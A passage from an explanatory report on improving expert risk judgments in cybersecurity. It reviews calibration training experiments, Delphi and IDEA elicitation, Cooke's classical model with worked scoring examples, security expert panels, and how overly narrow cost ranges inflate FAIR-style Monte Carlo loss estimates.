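| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Unrelated task | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. Students who received it rarely answered 0% or 100%, and they became slightly underconfident on the easy slides. The lecture improved resolution, and students who heard it dated 71% of the hard slides correctly, up from 57%. But they seem to have overestimated how much they had learned, and they became much more overconfident on the easy slides.

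The control group's small changes also help with the Canadian results, since they suggest that taking a second test does little by itself.

On the hard slides, the lecture improved the average Brier score from 0.287 to 0.233, and the calibration feedback improved it from 0.293 to 0.259. The difference between those gains could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think calibration training is the better use of 45 minutes. Studying new attack methods may make a security team more overconfident as well as more knowledgeable. Calibration practice alone won't teach the team any more about which firms are exposed, though it will make them more honest about what they don't know. Stone and Opel recommend combining subject teaching with calibration training, though none of their groups received both.

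Kelly and Mandel found a hint of the same problem with knowledge. After training, analysts' ranges were slightly less likely to contain a city's true population when the analysts knew the city better. They gave narrower ranges for familiar cities, apparently narrower than their knowledge justified.

### Whether the effect lasts

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known early training experiments. Their trainees answered 200 general-knowledge questions per session, for either three or eleven sessions, and discussed their results after each session. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first session, so long courses may not be necessary.

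Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of these people between three months and a year later. They compared the results with those of 12 untrained people and eight experts who had studied calibration, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities was larger or which of two historical events came first.

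The untrained group was overconfident by 5.7 percentage points on average. The trained group was underconfident by 2.9 points and the experts by 6.8. When trained people claimed to be certain, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for the untrained. The trained group also had the lowest calibration error of the three. The experts did about as badly as the untrained group. They were underconfident because they knew that most people are overconfident and had overcorrected.

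So some effect of training had lasted for months, at least on trivia. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the trained group had become better judges. They had divided the questions into hard and easy ones, and a good judge's confidence should fall on hard questions by as much as accuracy does. The trained group's confidence fell only about 30% as much as its accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained group and 60% for the experts. Like untrained people, trained people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence was lower overall.

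Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that the trained group might have been lucky. The test questions were about as hard as the training questions, so the group's lower confidence happened to suit them. With easier questions, the same people would have looked badly underconfident. Kelly and Mandel reached a similar conclusion about a commercial course 44 years later.

The strongest evidence that calibration training has a lasting effect on forecasts of real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 volunteers over three tournament years of about nine months each. The questions included who would win Taiwan's presidential election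 and whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon.

The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training before they began. Among those who worked alone, overconfidence was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 points with it. Among those in teams, it was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 points with it, though the difference between the team groups could be due to chance. The benefit did not fade during the year.

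As in the other experiments, training mostly lowered confidence. Forecasters who worked alone were 64.9% confident on average without training and 63.5% with it. The outcome they considered most likely happened 60.7% of the time without training and 61.5% with it. So about two-thirds of the reduction in overconfidence came from lower confidence and the rest from slightly better predictions. In a separate analysis of the tournament, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12% in the first three years.

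Calibration practice was only part of that hour. Forecasters were also told to look for a reference class by asking how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. Nobody tested these parts separately, so the improvement may have come from using reference classes rather than from calibration practice. Most of the forecasters also spent several hours a week on their forecasts, and all of them, trained or not, received regular Brier scores. A security manager who takes a one-hour course and then makes one risk estimate a year gets much less practice and feedback.

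### From trivia to work

Employers pay for calibration training in the hope that practice on general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as Shakespeare and the planets, will improve estimates about computer networks. Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) examined this directly in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, a small study at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They trained 36 people, mostly graduate students with industry experience. The participants gave 90% confidence ranges, saw the correct answers and discussed how to improve.

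Fourteen participants answered four sets of general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam, and their median hit rate rose from 40% to 80%. Twenty-nine answered three sets of questions about open-source software, such as how many lines of code a program contained or how many years of work had gone into it, and their median hit rate rose from 10% to 70%. The hit rate on software started lower even though these participants knew far more about software than about dams, so working in a field does not teach people how wide their ranges about it should be.

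From the second set of software questions onwards, participants also received more facts about each project and a table of similar projects. Goldenson and Stoddard call these "reference points", and they amount to a small reference class. The middle of a typical range was off by 88% of the true value in the first set and by 19% in the third. The ranges widened sharply between the first and second sets, then narrowed in the third. So participants became more honest about their uncertainty and came closer to the right answers, which calibration feedback alone had not achieved in the art history experiment.

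The reference points probably account for some of the improvement. One participant worked out that programmers produce roughly 3,000 to 4,500 lines of code a year and used that to set both ends of a range. But no control group answered the later questions without this help, and the questions changed. The later sets included questions about the year a project began, for example. A guess five years off counts as an error of about a quarter of one percent, which makes the average error look smaller. Participants' errors on the general-knowledge questions also roughly halved, even though feedback on one piece of trivia helps little with the next, so some of the later questions may just have been easier.

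Seven of the people who answered software questions had taken the general-knowledge training the day before, and Goldenson and Stoddard compared them with seven who had not. Those with the extra training had higher hit rates on all three software sets, but the difference was statistically significant only for the second and had shrunk by the third. Their hit rates were higher because they gave wider ranges, and the middles of those ranges were not significantly closer to the truth. The habit of giving wide ranges seems to have carried over for a day, though one of the seven admitted returning to "bad habits" on the first set and widening the ranges only afterwards. With seven people in each group, the comparison is only weak evidence.

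Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested transfer over a longer period by having 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of challenging general-knowledge training on an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. They call the result a proof of concept because the effect was small. Feedback does not always help with professional questions. Kelly and Mandel list a 2023 study of predictions about cancer trials, by Doussau and colleagues, among the cases where it did not.

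Training on real cases from the job avoids much of the transfer problem. In a frequently cited example, geologists at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had been giving a 40% chance of oil to sites where fewer than 20% of wells produced any. The company gave them files on old wells with the results removed, asked for probabilities, and then told them what the drillers had found. Afterwards, about three in ten of the sites they rated at 30% produced oil. The exercise taught the geologists about oil as well as about their own confidence, though this is a company success story and not a controlled trial. Security teams could do something similar with files from past incidents and near misses, if they had enough of them.

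### Rare events

The training experiments provide little evidence on whether training improves estimates for events with a 5% chance. IARPA chose tournament questions that were hard to predict and avoided events it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely. In the true/false exercises, someone who knows nothing should answer 50%, so moving an overconfident answer towards 50% usually improves it.

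Lowering confidence can make forecasts of rare events less accurate. A team that gives a ransomware attack a 5% chance next year is 95% confident that it won't happen. Suppose 5% is right, but the team has just learned that people who feel 95% sure are often wrong, so it lowers its confidence to 80%. Its forecast of an attack is now 20%, four times the true probability. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.07, which is worse than the 0.05 it would get by forecasting 0%.

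Friedman advises national security officials who think something is unlikely to treat the chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. That fits the statements in the survey, but it would be bad advice for an insurer pricing ransomware policies. A cautious estimate for a rare event is close to the rate in a good reference class, and people can learn to look up that rate without practicing on trivia questions.

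The case for training is stronger for ranges, such as the incident cost ranges that many firms feed into simulations of their yearly losses. Most people's ranges are much too narrow, so telling people to widen them usually helps. But the most extreme losses may still fall outside the wider ranges. In an early training study, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard business students for 98% ranges, and 41% of the true values fell outside them. After feedback, 23% still did, more than ten times the 2% expected from well-calibrated ranges.

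None of these studies scored trained security staff on real incidents. The closest are Hubbard's comparison of IT analysts with their clients, which was not randomised, and the software questions at Carnegie Mellon, which were not about attacks. An article on cybersecurity published by INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, criticises the field for relying on overconfident experts and for failing to measure how well its forecasts perform. The same lack of measurement applies to calibration training, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

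A proper trial of whether training improves ransomware estimates would need many organisations. Suppose trained teams give each firm a 10% chance of being attacked within a year when the true rate is 5%. Researchers would need to follow about 240 firms for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting even that error, and more if attacks come in waves that hit many firms at once. Comparing trained teams with untrained ones would take still more firms. Scoring both groups on frequent events, such as clicks on test phishing emails, could show within months whether training improves estimates at work, though not whether it improves estimates of ransomware.

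## Pooling several experts' judgments

Calibration training works on one expert at a time. An organisation with several experts can also combine their answers, and even a simple average usually helps. Compared with picking one expert's answer at random, averaging removes the part of the error that comes from disagreement among the experts. It doesn't remove the error they share, which is the distance between the average and the truth.

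Hemming, Hanea and colleagues say in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that groups of 5 to 12 people typically improve on individuals, with diminishing returns after that. The improvement depends on people making different mistakes, so it is small when they all rely on the same sources.

Structured elicitation is meant to draw on several experts without letting one dominate. Delphi and the IDEA protocol mainly control how experts exchange information before they settle on an answer, while Cooke's classical model mainly determines how much weight each expert's answer gets.

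### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same question anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see a structured summary of everyone's answers, and the answers are combined statistically (*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, 2025). Anonymity is meant to make people respond to an argument and not to the seniority of whoever made it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a large recent example, with 272 experts and three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. In October, they saw the distribution of all the ratings, read the anonymized reasons, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November with October's results. For questions about who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for it, the researchers counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of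 the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it.

Security researchers have used Delphi in the same way. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a study by Campbell in which 20 practitioners took three rounds to agree on the main problems in social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access) and on countermeasures. The paper warns that Delphi supports a claim about "*expert consensus* and nothing stronger".

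That warning is right, because the procedure never compares answers with outcomes. Experts who move towards the group's median after seeing it will agree more, even if nobody has learned anything about attacks. Agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same level of agreement in the first round.

For numerical questions, the panel's estimate is a summary statistic of the experts' final-round answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as the panel and lets the user choose the statistic. For rare events, this choice can affect the estimate more than the rounds do. If nine experts put the chance of an incident at 1% and the tenth puts it at 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 4.9%.

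### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss them, usually with a facilitator who steers them towards their disagreements. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst aggregates these, typically with equal weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses the protocol for AI risks, calls it a modified Delphi process and notes that the experts don't have to reach consensus.

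The discussion is most useful for checking whether the experts are answering the same question, for example whether they all mean the same thing by "attack". A Delphi summary would show that two estimates differ, but in a conversation the experts can quickly explain why.

For quantities such as costs, practitioners often ask four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
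3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

According to Hemming and colleagues, people are less overconfident when they give a range and then say how confident they are in it than when they must supply a range for a fixed confidence level such as 90%. The analyst then has to convert everyone's ranges to the same level. Suppose a security manager is 70% confident that an incident would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, with a best estimate of $600,000. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/70, which gives a range of about $86,000 to $2.4 million.

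This stretching is crude for costs. If the manager had been only 50% confident, the lower limit would have been minus $120,000. The upper limit would have been about $3.1 million, which may still be far too low if the losses have a heavy tail.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol by email on 58 people in eight groups, who answered 13 questions about future monitoring results on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at a given reef. A group's averaged answers were often more accurate and better calibrated than those of its median member, and estimates improved after discussion. Some individuals beat their group, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones. Holm and colleagues had found much the same about experience and self-ratings in cybersecurity.

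### Cooke's classical model

A test might identify the best estimators if credentials cannot. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model on this principle in the late 1980s. Experts answer seed questions along with the target questions that the client wants answered. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions and uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the target questions.

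The expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A seed question might be what percentage of a company's staff will click on next month's test phishing email. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 puts a 5% chance on a figure below 30, an even chance on one below 50, and a 5% chance on one above 70. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

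Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the scoring. The first score, statistical accuracy, compares the share of true values that fell into each bin (s) with the share that should have (p). With N seed questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

and looks up the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. That probability is the score. T is zero when the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they diverge.

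Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. The true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across Anna's four bins and 3, 2, 2, 3 across Ben's. Anna's T is 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)], or 0.89, and her score is 0.83. Ben's T is 15.0 and his score is 0.0018. The table shows the steps between these two results.

| True values in each bin | Misses outside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
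|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (Anna) | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (Ben) | 6 | 0.0018 |

An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which measures how concentrated the expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. (For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100.) If r is the share of that interval's length that lies in each bin, then

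information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

averaged over the questions. The score is zero for someone whose answers spread the probability evenly over the interval. If Anna always answers 30, 50 and 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, her information score is 0.55. If Ben always answers 40, 50 and 60, his is 1.15.

A high information score does not always mean a narrow range. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because the expert puts almost half the probability between 15 and 17.

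An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

as long as the statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off, and is zero if it does not. Anna's product is 0.83 × 0.55, or 0.46, and Ben's is 0.0018 × 1.15, or 0.002. Even without a cut-off, Ben gets less than half a percent of the weight. His narrower ranges could never have saved him. Among 322 experts whose results Hanea and Nane plotted, information scores ran from 0.25 to 3.81, a factor of about 15, while Anna's statistical accuracy is more than 400 times Ben's.

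To choose the cut-off, the analyst treats the pooled answer as one more expert, scores it on the seed questions, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

The pool averages the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) explains why with an example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution that spreads from 0 to 11, which fairly represents their disagreement.

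### How much ten questions can show

Anna's 0.83 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least as far from the ideal about 83% of the time, if the questions were independent. It is not the share of her ranges that were right, which was 80%, or the probability that she is calibrated. It is also the highest score possible on ten questions, because ten true values cannot split into the ideal 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. A perfect 1 requires at least 20 questions.

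The score depends only on which bin the true value falls into. If an expert's upper limit for an incident's cost is $10 million, a true cost of $11 million and one of $1 billion count as the same miss. The score also doesn't reward an accurate best estimate. By convention, a true value that equals the median goes into the bin below it. Hemming and colleagues imagine an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. The four bins then contain 1, 9, 0 and 0 true values, and the expert scores only 0.003.

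Hanea and Nane give a less extreme case. Two experts have identical 90% ranges, but four of one expert's medians happen to equal the true values, which lowers that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. They advise against reading anything into such a gap and say the score should only be used to separate clearly poor experts from the rest. Still, if the two experts have equal information scores, the one who scored 0.83 gets about twice the weight of the one who scored 0.39.

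Luck also has a large effect on the results. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will miss two or fewer of ten seed questions 38% of the time, and a calibrated expert will miss three or more 7% of the time. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies, up from the traditional eight to ten.

More questions help less if the answers depend on one another. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated calibrated experts answering questions whose answers shared a common cause, such as the same indicator in several regions. With ten independent questions, 2.9% of these experts had calibration scores below 0.05. With ten fairly strongly dependent questions, 10.3% did, and with 100 equally dependent questions, 62.3% did. Each extra question added to the apparent evidence against the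 experts but gave the analyst little new information.

A panel on political violence answered 21 questions about attacks and conflicts in various regions and periods, but Calleo estimates that these carried about as much information as 11 independent questions. Seed questions about phishing, ransomware and stolen passwords in the same quarter would probably overlap in the same way.

Analysts also have to pick seed questions that test the right knowledge. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions in the experts' own subject to questions about the past or neighbouring subjects, and want seed questions to have the same format as the target questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, cite research in which experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use scores from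 a calibration course as weights.

### The validation record

Cooke and Goossens collected the results of 45 expert panels, most of them run by or with Delft. The panels produced more than 67,000 probability distributions on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes, dams and bank risks. Each pool and expert was scored by multiplying statistical accuracy by information. The performance-weighted pool scored higher than both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, one expert received all the weight, so the pool was the same as the best expert's estimates. The equal-weight pool scored highest in one panel.

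The individual experts did much worse than the pools. Of the 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's plot, 73% had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Hanea and Nane also scored 222 pools, a third of them equally weighted, from 74 studies, and only 6.7% of these pools fell below 0.05. Much of the improvement therefore comes from pooling itself. In the 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, the performance-weighted pool was clearly better calibrated than the equal-weight pool in about half, and the two were too close to tell apart in another 41%.

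All these comparisons are in-sample: the analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which favours performance weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 further studies. In-sample, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one. They then set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pools on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. On this test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times.

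The weighted pools won because their distributions were about twice as informative. Their statistical accuracy was lower, at about 75% of the equal-weight figure.

Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 516 experts. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights out of sample in 42 of the studies. They were again more informative but less statistically accurate, with an average accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The score is the product of accuracy and informativeness, so a pool that is half as accurate and twice as informative scores the same. Whether the added informativeness justifies the lost accuracy depends on the decision. For example, a company deciding how much cyber insurance to buy may prefer a wide range that contains the loss to a narrow one that misses it.

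The weights given to individual experts were also unstable. One of the 49 studies asked 20 experts about melting ice sheets and had 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways to choose the questions that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of those eight received all the weight under some choices and none under others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

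They also tested whether some experts are really more accurate than others or just luckier. For each study, they shuffled the panel's answers 1,000 times, randomly reassigning the answers to each question among imaginary experts. Shuffling spreads a consistently good expert's answers across the panel, so hardly anyone in a shuffled panel earns a high score. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was there in 20.

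This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions. But all the questions came from one elicitation, so the test doesn't show that the same people would be better next year or on a different kind of question.

### The dispute over weighting

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, criticised the model in a 2008 comment. Hemming and colleagues cite him for the point that the ideal test is how weights perform on questions that did not help set them. Calleo lists him among critics who objected that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions, and that statistical accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. (Proper rules, such as the Brier score, reward people for stating what they believe.)

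Cooke and Goossens say that the full weight, with its information score and cut-off, is proper over a large number of questions, which leaves open whether it is proper over ten. The out-of-sample studies answer Clemen's other point more directly, though they can only test the weights on more seed questions.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also objects that the early comparisons judged the pools by the product of statistical accuracy and information, which is also the formula for the weights. This gives an advantage to a method that maximises the product. Cross-validation does not remove that advantage, because Colson and Cooke used the same product on the held-out questions.

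Performance weights have a smaller lead on other measures. Cooke and colleagues compared the pools' medians with the true values. The plain average of the experts' medians was typically 1.58 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted pool's median, and 1.29 times as far as the equal-weight pool's median. So more than half of the improvement came from averaging whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

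Calleo used simulations to score pooled judgments on new questions, with a standard measure of error for quantiles. Performance weights without a cut-off gave 16% to 19% less error than equal weights. With the cut-off chosen in the usual way, they gave between 6% less error and 1% more. The experts were simulated and every panel included some bad ones, but the results suggest that concentrating the weight on one or two people loses much of the benefit of pooling.

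Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to their reef experts and found that weighting the experts by performance added little to calibration. The median statistical accuracy of the eight groups was 0.36 with equal weights and with three of the four versions of performance weighting. The 90% ranges contained the truth about 85% of the time either way. The versions that used a cut-off or adjusted the weights for each question gave narrower ranges, with information scores of about 1.6 to 1.7 against 1.14. When the ends of the experts' ranges were averaged, as IDEA studies often do, the resulting ranges contained the truth only 77% of the time. For this panel, averaging probabilities instead improved that rate more than weighting did.

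Hemming and colleagues still see value in seed questions, because the answers can be used to check whether the final pool is any good, whichever weights it uses. They add that weighting is not guaranteed to improve the pool. They had trouble finding reef questions that monitoring would answer within three to six months. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most studies take one to three person-months, including time spent developing the seed questions.

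Weighting should matter most when some panel members are much worse than the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found this with panels of language models, where the advantage of Cooke's weights became clearer after the researchers added unreliable members.

An analyst can believe that some experts are better and still use equal weights, because ten questions may not be enough to tell which ones. Cooke and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the shuffling test refutes equal weighting because equal weighting assumes that experts do not differ.

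### Panels on information security

Several groups have used the classical model for security, usually because they had no data. Ryan and colleagues argued in *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012) that experiments, surveys and observation had all failed to supply enough sound figures. Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgment wrote the questions and tested them on a small group of security experts. The final interviews covered seed questions and target questions. The answers became prior distributions for models of cyber attacks. Analysts are supposed to revise these starting estimates once data arrive.

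Cooke and Goossens' database has an entry called "infosec" that may be the same panel, with 13 experts and ten seed questions.

| Infosec panel | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 0.71 | 1.72 | 1.22 |
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| Best single expert | 0.31 | 2.23 | 0.70 |

Both pools did well, and the difference between 0.71 and 0.80 is not meaningful with only ten questions. Performance weighting scored higher overall because its distributions were more concentrated. These scores are in-sample and cover only the ten seed questions. The study's other 22 quantities had no known answers to compare with the estimates.

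Sommestad and colleagues used Cooke's weights in their 2012 study of remote code execution. Experts estimated how often attacks would succeed in 24 scenarios, 16 against servers and eight against clients (programs on users' own machines). The pooled estimates ran from 15% to 67% for servers and from 43% to 67% for clients, depending on the defences in place. The researchers asked experts because no quantitative data existed on how difficult the attacks were, so they had no measured success rates to check the answers against.

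Sommestad, Holm and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts*, did the same for software that alerts administrators to attacks. They asked 165 experts about 24 scenarios and weighted each expert's answers by their score on test questions. In the pooled answers, having a detection system at all mattered most, followed by tuning it to its surroundings. An up-to-date database of known attacks mattered less than whether the flaw being attacked was well known and had a fix. They too used experts because experiments and observations were difficult and costly.

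A large panel makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose all 165 experts were equally overconfident, with 90% ranges that contained the truth 70% of the time. On ten test questions, about 63 of them would miss two or fewer by chance and look well calibrated. Those 63 would get more weight even though they were no better calibrated than the rest. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts for this kind of work, and prefer interviews or supervised meetings.

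In a case from Graz, Austria, analysts calculated a risk figure from several experts' pooled estimates. The experts gave a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the system is, and how much damage results. The analysts weighted the experts by how statistically accurate and informative their answers to seed questions were. They then propagated the pooled distributions along an attack path, the chain of steps an attacker would take.

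The classical model needs quantiles with stated probabilities, but a "minimum" comes with no stated probability, so someone has to decide whether it means the 5% point or something more extreme. Errors also multiply when the estimates are combined. If the experts' figures for frequency, vulnerability and damage are each double the true value, the calculated risk is eight times too high. Experts could score well on seed questions and still make these errors, unless the questions covered all three quantities.

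The cyber defence exercise compared estimates with observed attacks, but those estimates came from a separate survey. For these panels, confidence in the target estimates depends on assuming that people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions. Cooke and Goossens treat this as a judgment that the client must make. They say that if no relevant seed questions exist, the analyst should replace performance weighting with a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion.

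They could check the assumption in one study, of office rents. Five experts answered 16 seed questions about rents in large Dutch cities, and the targets were rents on an investment firm's own properties. One expert, a portfolio manager, received all the weight. On the seed questions, the manager's statistical accuracy was 0.33, against 0.06 for the equal-weight pool. A year later, when the actual rents were known, statistical accuracy on the seeds and targets together was 0.82 for the manager and 0.005 for the equal-weight pool. However, the equal-weight pool's medians were slightly closer to the actual rents.

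The seeds and targets in that study were the same kind of quantity, from the same country and market. Even then, good scores don't guarantee useful knowledge. In another of the database's panels, traders who forecast the opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange had a statistical accuracy of 0.95, but they predicted it no better than a historical average.

Security panels rarely have seed questions as close to their target questions as the rents were. An analyst who wants the yearly chance of ransomware at one hospital could ask experts to predict the number of hospitals that criminals will claim to have attacked next month. The answer would arrive quickly, but it would test only whether the experts know the general rate, not whether they can tell how exposed this hospital is.

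## Risk models that combine frequency and loss

To decide how much money to set aside for ransomware, a hospital needs to know both the yearly chance of an attack and how much one would cost. Organisations combine the frequency and cost of incidents in quantitative risk models. Wang, Neil and Fenton describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as one of the most popular models for cybersecurity. Experts often supply its inputs, and the calculation can make their errors much larger.

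FAIR splits risk into loss event frequency and loss magnitude, and then divides each further. *MAGIC* (2022) explains that loss event frequency depends on how often attackers try to breach the organisation and on the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a company expects four serious attempts a year and each has a 5% chance of success, it should expect 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years. Loss magnitude includes direct costs, such as repairs and downtime, and the costs of other people's reactions, such as fines and lost customers. Analysts can skip the finer divisions if they have good figures for the larger quantity.

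Experts usually give ranges for these inputs, and the analyst turns each range into a probability distribution. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which means it generates many possible years at random. For each year, it

1. draws the number of incidents from a distribution that averages 0.2,
2. draws a cost for each incident from the loss distribution, and
3. adds up the costs.

After the model simulates 100,000 years, the share of years with losses above $10 million is its estimate of the chance of losing more than that much in a year. A loss exceedance curve plots this chance for every loss amount. Analysts can show decision-makers the whole distribution or a single number such as the average, according to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020).

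A security team might give a 90% range of $100,000 to $10 million for the cost of an incident. The analyst models this range as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, so costs are never negative but can be very high. The median cost is $1 million, ten times the lower limit and a tenth of the upper one. With an average of 0.2 incidents a year, about 82% of simulated years have no incident. Annual losses exceed $1 million in about 10% of simulated years, $10 million in about 1% and $100 million in about 0.01%.

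### How narrow ranges distort the result

The mean cost of an incident is higher than the $1 million median because a few incidents are very expensive. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the log of the cost. On a log scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, so σ is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is about $2.7 million. At 0.2 incidents a year, the expected annual loss is about $0.5 million.

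Suppose the team's "90%" ranges contain the true cost only 60% of the time. A 60% range extends only 0.842 standard deviations either side of its middle value, so σ is 2.74 and the mean is about $42 million. The expected annual loss rises to $8.4 million, though the team's range and its middle value haven't changed.

| True costs inside the range | Mean cost of an incident | Expected annual loss | Incidents costing over $100 million | Mean cost if no incident can cost over $100 million |
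|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.7 million | $0.5 million | 0.05% | $2.6 million |
| 80% | $5.0 million | $1.0 million | 0.5% | $4.4 million |
| 70% | $11.8 million | $2.4 million | 1.9% | $7.1 million |
| 60% | $42 million | $8.4 million | 4.6% | $10.8 million |

A 60% hit rate is a realistic assumption, since the Canadian analysts' ranges contained the true value only about 65% to 75% of the time even after calibration training.

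The $42 million figure is unreliable because about 85% of it comes from the few incidents that cost more than $100 million. If the company can't lose more than $100 million, the mean is $10.8 million, about four times the original estimate instead of sixteen. The calculation also assumes that the middle value is right and that costs fall above the range as often as below it. Even so, overprecision distorts the expected loss here more than a large error in frequency would, since doubling the number of incidents only doubles the expected loss.

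The result also depends on which distribution the analyst chooses. An earlier version of the Open FAIR risk analysis standard asked for a confidence level in the most likely value. The Open Group has since replaced that with a choice of distribution. One common choice, the PERT distribution, takes a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. With values of $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, its mean is $2.35 million, close to the lognormal figure, but no simulated incident can cost more than $10 million. If the experts meant a 90% range, about one incident in twenty should cost more than that. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) draws losses from a lognormal distribution fitted to industry data, and acknowledges that even this understates the most extreme losses. Simulating more years makes the result more stable but doesn't correct a wrong distribution.

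### The case against coloured matrices

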